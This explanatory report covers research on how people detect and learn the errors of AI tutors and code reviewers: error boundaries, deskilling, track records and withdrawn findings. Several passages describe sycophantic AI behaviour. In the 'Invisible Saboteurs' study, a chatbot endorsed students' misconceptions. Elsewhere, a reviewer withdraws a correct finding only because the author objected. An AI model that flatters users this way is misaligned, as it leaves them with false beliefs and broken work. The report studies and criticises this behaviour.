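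Students who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors and took about as long. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made students more reflective, but asking Maddox for another hint is not a way to check the first one, because the new hint could also be wrong.

In fact Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all the hints in advance. They also couldn't report what students learned, because many missed the final test when classes were cancelled. The experiment shows that one sentence can change how students use a tutor, but not whether it helps them catch errors or learn more.

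### When the AI agrees with a learner's mistake

An AI can also leave people with false beliefs by endorsing the ones they already hold. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted faults. The students used a chatbot that went along with their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one each student closed.

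Students closed an average of 49.3% of the gap with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, and the 4.8% is not reliably different from no improvement. One student suggested a mistaken idea to the agreeable chatbot, received code unrelated to the real fault, and spent several more messages trying to make it run.

Students also rated their belief in 12 statements about each program, before and after. The correcting chatbot shifted their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one left them roughly unchanged. Bo and colleagues conclude that agreement reinforces misconceptions, but these ratings only show that it failed to correct them. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct, and the number of statements students got right did not differ reliably between the two.

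Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some who got worse answers from it blamed their own questions. The gap in performance is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers encouraged students to start from their own theories, and a separate model that knew the planted faults told both chatbots which theories were wrong, information that ordinary chatbots don't have. Still, a similar exchange could easily happen in code review, for example if a developer replied to a correct finding with "this list can never be empty" and an agreeable reviewer withdrew the finding.

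An AI tutor can leave mistakes uncorrected even if nobody designed it to be agreeable. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) classified 1,170 replies that Gemini gave to children in a classroom who were solving tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. Gemini should have pointed out a mistake in 555 of those replies, but it missed the mistake in 371 (67%). It told one child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. In a small pilot, it missed 8 of 45 mistakes, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the setting. In the classroom, Gemini reported a nonexistent mistake in only 48 replies, so a child there was far more likely to keep a misconception than to pick up a new one from a false alarm.

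### Helping people correct their own mistakes

Someone who has made a mistake could learn from an explanation of it or from having to fix it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared the two in 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a rectangular field with fencing on three sides. The participants practised on three similar problems. In one, a yard had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the correct equation was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

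After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus an AI's account of their particular error. The fourth group had to work towards the answer with an AI tutor that asked questions. For instance, one person wrote x + 2y = 500 for the yard. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the person answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side, and the person arrived at the right equation.

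The tutor's questions led people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors. On harder versions of the practice problems, this group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups with explanations. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the group had no advantage on the two test questions that went beyond what people had practised. Guided correction took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other groups, so some of the benefit may come from more practice. The test followed immediately, so it did not measure whether the benefit lasted.

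Adding personalised explanations to the general one had no detectable benefit, perhaps because they were redundant. Explanations of any kind did not reliably teach people more than the correct answer alone, although people who received them rated the feedback as more effective. Asher and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to use an explanation, and may learn as much by comparing their answer with the right one. If so, an AI reviewer that describes an author's error in more detail may please the author without teaching them more.

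It also seems to matter that the tutor stepped in after every error. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that students could consult when they wished. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and the gains on standardised tests were small.

If an AI reviewer uses guided correction when its finding is wrong, good questions could lead the author step by step to a false conclusion. This experiment could not reveal that risk because the researchers had given the tutor the right equation for every problem, whereas an AI reviewer has no answer key.

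### Whether AI help weakens skill

People need some skill to recognise a wrong finding, so it matters whether regular help from an AI erodes that skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from 2026, with three randomised experiments on 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

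| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had got their answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

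In that experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for the few who reported not using it. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

People who took answers from the AI probably missed practice that the others had, and the remaining problems felt more tedious without it. A session of about 15 minutes can hardly make someone lose the ability to add fractions. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect might fade within hours or build up over months. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, which made it easy to stop trying.

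Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that AI help impaired developers' understanding of an unfamiliar programming library without making them significantly faster on average. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 mostly junior engineers averaged 50% on a later quiz if they had used AI and 67% if they had not, with the largest gap on debugging questions. Developers need debugging skills to check an AI reviewer's claim that their code has a bug.

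Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Trattner describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that AI use raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how those who adopted it differed from the rest. In another study, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt this evidence: the patients differed between the two periods, only 19 doctors took part, and other measures of detection did not significantly decline.

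AI help does not always harm skill either. Trattner also cites an experiment on a changing decision task in which AI help improved performance and the researchers detected no later loss of skill. In the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, restricting GPT-4 to hints removed the harm to exam scores, though students learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on how people's AI use affected their own practice helped them perform later without AI, and that using AI less was not enough on its own. The important difference seems to be whether people still do the thinking they want to get better at.

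### A wrong finding rewritten as a lesson

Once someone has shown that a finding is wrong, a teacher can use it as an incorrect worked example. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes errors in an AI's feedback on a mock statistics exam. In 30 cases, the model assumed the wrong scale for the independent variable in a regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another.

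In an invented case of that kind, a survey records people's income and their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The regression gives income a coefficient of 0.05. A student writes that predicted satisfaction is 0.05 points higher for every extra €1,000 of income, and the AI marks this as wrong.

| Part of the lesson | Content |
|---|---|
| The AI's claim (wrong) | Predicted satisfaction is 0.05 points higher for every extra euro. |
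| The step that failed | The AI assumed that one unit of income in the data is one euro. |
| The evidence against it | The survey's notes list income in thousands of euros. At 0.05 points per euro, an extra €200 would also be enough to move someone from 0 to 10. |
| The corrected reasoning | A coefficient gives the change in the prediction for one unit of the variable. One unit here is €1,000, so the student was right. |

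The learner should first see only the claim, labelled as wrong, and the survey's notes, and try to find the failed step. A beginner may need a pointer to the word "euro". The €200 calculation is useful because it shows the mistake to someone who has never heard of a coefficient. The learner might also learn to watch for confused units in AI feedback, but knowing how an AI typically fails is different from knowing what a coefficient means.

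A new problem then tests whether the learner has understood. Suppose the same survey records distance to work in tens of kilometres, with a coefficient of −0.3, and the learner is asked how much predicted satisfaction changes for one extra kilometre. The correct answer is that it falls by 0.03. A learner who answers that it falls by 0.3 has made the same mistake as the AI.

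## How people learn where an AI reviewer goes wrong

A student who knows that an AI tends to confuse units can tell which findings to ask someone else to check, even if the student could not judge them alone.

### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this kind of knowledge measurable. An AI's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, and a user's *mental model* of the boundary is their belief about where it lies. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses much the same definition.

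A developer's mental model of an AI reviewer's mistakes can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose the reviewer misjudges database code only when it involves dates. A developer who distrusts all its comments on databases has *over-generalised*. One who distrusts only its comments on the one date function it got wrong has *over-fitted*, and will accept wrong comments about other date functions.

To study how people learn where an AI goes wrong, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, players either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed a button that gave the true one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The defects were random, so nobody could learn to spot them. Players saw the result after every choice, and they could earn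 money only by using those results to learn when Marvin failed.

In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. It took about 45 rounds, and several more losses, to work out that colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when one condition described all of Marvin's errors (red squares, say) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that met the condition, as long as it never erred on the others. When it also erred on 15% of the others, only about half of the players made the best choice, and they hardly improved.

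The payments may explain part of that last result. With errors on both sides, accepting Marvin's answer outside the boundary earned 1 cent on average instead of 4, so players had less to gain from learning where the boundary was. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably removed some honest players who never learned the boundary. An AI reviewer's errors are probably less regular than any of Marvin's.

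### When an update moves the boundary

A more accurate version of an AI can make its experienced users worse off. Suppose an AI code reviewer reports 100 findings, and a developer has learned that its findings about test files are always wrong. An update then fixes that weakness but introduces a new one. The table applies the payments from the game, and the developer gains or loses nothing on findings they ignore.

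| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 findings about test files | All wrong | All right |
| 15 findings about database code | All right | All wrong |
| 65 other findings | All right | All right |
| Precision | 80% | 85% |
| Earnings of a developer who ignores test-file findings and accepts the rest | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings of a developer who accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 |

The update helps the developer who never learned anything about the reviewer, but it hurts the one who did, because that developer now ignores 20 correct findings and accepts 15 wrong ones.

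The same research team tested this with Marvin in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compared with players who had no update, players did better if the update only removed errors and worse if it introduced new ones. Their scores later stabilised as they learned where the updated Marvin went wrong, but they had the benefit of seeing the right answer after every choice.

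Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the table it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. Retraining one model that predicted hospital deaths on more data improved its accuracy, but its compatibility score was only 40%. They found that a training method that penalises new errors more heavily could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy.

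The team behind an AI reviewer could calculate the score by running both versions on old work with known problems. It could then post a notice such as "the new version is worse on database code" so that users know what to relearn. The experiment did not test such notices.

### Teaching the boundary with examples and rules

Researchers have tried to teach people where an AI goes wrong in advance, so that they don't have to learn by losing money on its mistakes. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had people work through selected questions with an AI and draw their own lessons about when to rely on it. People who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, but the same group reported in a later paper that only about half of the participants described the AI's weak areas accurately.

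That later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), therefore put the lessons into words. An algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in a sentence. In each lesson, the learner answered an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule for the group, with more examples. Learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

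The researchers tested this on two tasks: finding traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each traffic-light condition.

| | Correct, traffic lights | Correct, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After examples and feedback, without rules | 80.4% | – |
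| After full lessons with rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After full lessons, with advice at each decision | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice at each decision | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Full lessons significantly improved results on traffic lights. Lessons without rules did not, but results from the two kinds of lesson differed by only about 2 points, which is too little to show that the rules helped. The lessons had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the people that there was little to gain, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often indicated uncertainty anyway. Telling people at each decision whether to use the AI did not reliably help on either task, and it may have worsened results on the exam questions.

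Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why the lessons had failed with a language model in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). GPT-3.5 did have teachable weaknesses, but the algorithm described them poorly. Showing a stronger model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better. They also argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, since people may know the AI is likely to be wrong and still use its answer because they have no better one.

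The researchers therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the 2023 study's rules, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the AI's failures. The questions were the same both times and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, because the researchers had struggled to get usable answers from crowd workers.

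The results varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, though each subject had only one or two questions. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied rules to questions that the rules didn't clearly cover. This mistake is easy to make with a rule such as "often wrong about complex reasoning". A rule such as "often misses a check in the calling code" is easier to apply, because a developer can see whether a finding depends on such a check.

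Rules may also work in a way their writers didn't intend. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how an AI performed on particular kinds of case. In one of their tasks, people became more accurate mainly because they relied on the AI more in all the other cases, not because they caught more of the errors they had been told about. This is still a benefit, because a reader who knows that a reviewer is weak on dates can accept its comments on spelling with less worry.

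### Track records by type of finding

A track record uses accuracy figures to show where an AI goes wrong. Everyone in the 2023 experiment, including people who had no lessons, saw a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. The AI was 78% accurate overall, 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, and 62% on images with one to four. Because everyone saw the card, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

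The card is also partly impractical, because people can't know that an image contains one to four traffic lights without finding them, which is the task itself. Its figure for daytime or overcast images (75%) is easier to use. An AI reviewer's categories should likewise be ones that people can recognize from the finding itself, such as "claims that something is missing" or "concerns a figure", rather than "subtle bugs".

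A reviewer's record can also mislead when it covers few findings. If 15 of a reviewer's 20 past findings about security were right, its record is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Reporting "15 of 20 were right" instead of "75%" lets the reader see how small the sample is. Splitting the record into more types of finding makes the record for each type more informative but bases it on fewer findings.

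### Learning without feedback

People can learn from experience where an AI goes wrong only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people got no feedback, a language model that had argued for a false answer four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times. Even with feedback, people's reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance only if they had been told that the model was repeatedly wrong and were already very confident in their own answer.

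Everyday use of AI seldom provides such feedback. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, questions the assumption that users keep learning. People who get a mediocre summary may assume that the AI can do no better, so they settle into habits.

Feedback in AI review is also lopsided. A developer who accepts a wrong finding may find out when a test breaks, but one who rejects a correct finding may hear nothing until the bug causes trouble months later, when nobody remembers the comment. Because developers seldom learn that a finding they rejected was correct, they can come to think the reviewer is less accurate than it is. A team could correct for this by having someone check a random sample of rejected findings every month and tell the people who rejected them the results.

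### What errors do to trust

Research on older, simpler algorithms found that people often abandon them after minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than human advisers, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. Dismissing a reviewer entirely after a few false alarms is an extreme case of over-generalising. OpenAI prefers precision over recall because it fears developers will do this.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found a milder reaction to generative AI. They showed 577 American adults a tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid the most they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

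| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate people had seen. Bids fell steadily with more errors, but much less than the tool's value did. People undervalued the best tool most. They had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves rather than the tool. Still, the bids don't suggest that people give up on a tool after a few mistakes.

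Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was about a cent and not significant. This is mildly reassuring about AI reviewers that find deep bugs but sometimes misread a simple sentence.

According to research cited in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), presenting a system as a social actor capable of "missteps" helps people forgive its errors, so they tolerate evidence that should make them reconsider its reliability. A reviewer that apologises for each false alarm could keep its users' goodwill without helping them learn its weaknesses.

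The timing of an error could also matter, although Anthis and colleagues did not set out to test it. Suppose a reader starts by expecting half of a reviewer's findings to be right, and gives that expectation the weight of two past findings. After nine right findings and one wrong one, the reader should expect 83% of findings to be right, whatever the order. If the wrong finding comes last, the estimate falls from 91% to 83%. If it comes first, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%, and a reader who stops there never sees the nine right findings.

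An early error is therefore harder to recover from, even for a perfectly logical reader, because it can stop the reader from learning where the reviewer goes wrong. This is a reason to show new users the best-supported findings first, though that could leave them unprepared for the weaker ones. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Dhuliawala and colleagues that traced how trust recovers after errors, but that study used an older system that only recommended answers to multiple-choice questions.

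### Rare errors and the price of vigilance

As an AI reviewer improves, its users get fewer chances to learn where it fails. A reviewer that is wrong about one finding in five makes about three mistakes in a review with 15 findings. One that is wrong about one in a hundred makes a mistake roughly once in seven reviews of that length, and the reader may not notice it. Even someone who has checked 50 findings of one type and found no errors can't rule out an error rate of nearly 6%.

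The remaining errors may also be harder to summarise. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether to teach people about a category of problems that an AI struggles with. *Coverage* is the share of the AI's errors that fall in the category, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers for every right one in it. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five categories with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A lesson about GPT-4o would be shorter, but it would leave out almost nine tenths of the model's errors.

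Rare errors also give people less reason to check. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Wharton's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative wrote with the help of generative AI. An employer may then reasonably accept occasional failures, delay using the AI, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

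The summary gives no figures, but a simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose checking a finding takes $2 worth of effort, and the employer can see only whether an error got through and pays a bonus when none does. Someone who skips the check loses the bonus only if the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, skipping loses a fifth of the bonus on average, so the bonus must be at least $10 per finding to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $200.

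The problem shrinks if the employer can pay for each error caught. That bonus must also be $200 when errors are rare, but the employer pays it for only one finding in a hundred, so the average cost stays at $2 per finding. But someone has to confirm that each error is real, or people will earn bonuses by rejecting correct findings. Checking a failing test is easier than checking a judgement that a proposal lacks originality.

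None of this measures how much worse people become at *detecting* errors as errors get rarer. Marvin was wrong about at least 15% of objects after its update, and Anthis and colleagues' tool failed on at least 10% of diagrams, so neither experiment resembles work with a reviewer that is almost always right. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI errors.

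Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate their checks on the weak tasks. A strategy game experiment in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) supports this. The researchers made the AI fail under specific conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the condition could lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on. The paper concludes that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

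### Visual perception as a boundary to teach

Current leading models have at least one weakness that is easy to describe, which is visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

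The corresponding rule for readers of an AI review would be to look at the image themselves whenever a finding depends on a chart, diagram or screenshot. They can usually tell from the finding whether the rule applies. Neither study tested whether teaching people such a rule helps them.

By the standards of Stringham and colleagues, this weakness has high coverage but probably a very low error ratio. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If half of the questions were visual and these models' errors followed the overall pattern, they would still be right on about 96% of the visual ones. The error boundary is also inconsistent, a trait that also made Marvin's errors hard to learn. The same five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues built the test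 from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary charts may cause fewer errors.

The rule may still be worth teaching because the check is so quick. If 4% of findings about images are wrong and acting on a wrong one wastes 15 minutes, a check that reliably catches the error saves 36 seconds on average. Counting the mugs takes less time than that. The same error rate would not justify spending an hour tracing a suspected bug. Users should also expect the rule to go out of date, since developers now know about this weakness and may fix it in an update.

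### What to do with a finding that was wrong

Readers can learn from a wrong finding only if they can still see it. Once someone has refuted a finding, the reviewer could delete it, mark it as withdrawn, or keep it and state why it was wrong. The experiments above didn't compare these options, but they do provide some indirect evidence.

Deleting a wrong finding protects people who haven't read it yet, but it makes the reviewer's track record look better than it is. Suppose 8 of a reviewer's 40 findings were wrong, and the team deletes 6 of those. The record now shows 32 correct findings out of 34, or 94%, although the reviewer's precision was 80%. People who had already acted on a deleted finding would also never learn that it was wrong. Companies may still be tempted to delete wrong findings, since Anthis and colleagues found that people are less willing to use a tool when they have seen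 more of its errors.

A "withdrawn" mark keeps the count accurate and gives readers the feedback that people in the persuasion experiment lacked. Telling people there that the model had been wrong did reduce its influence, which is some support for marking. But a bare mark doesn't show what kind of mistake the reviewer made, so readers may conclude that the reviewer is unreliable about everything.

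Keeping the reason for each withdrawal addresses this. For the finding about the empty list, the comment might begin, "Withdrawn: the calling code already checks for an empty list", followed by the original claim in smaller type. If several findings are withdrawn for the same reason, readers can learn that this reviewer tends to overlook checks elsewhere in the program, and the team can add an instruction about it. The lessons in the 2023 experiment also moved from single examples to broader rules. They are the closest thing to a test of this version, and their results were mixed.

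A note on a withdrawn finding should start with the reason for the withdrawal, because someone who skims the page may otherwise remember the false claim and miss the correction. It should also name the person who withdrew the finding and link to the evidence. An agreeable reviewer may withdraw a correct finding just because the author objected, and counting that as an error would teach people to distrust the reviewer where it was right.
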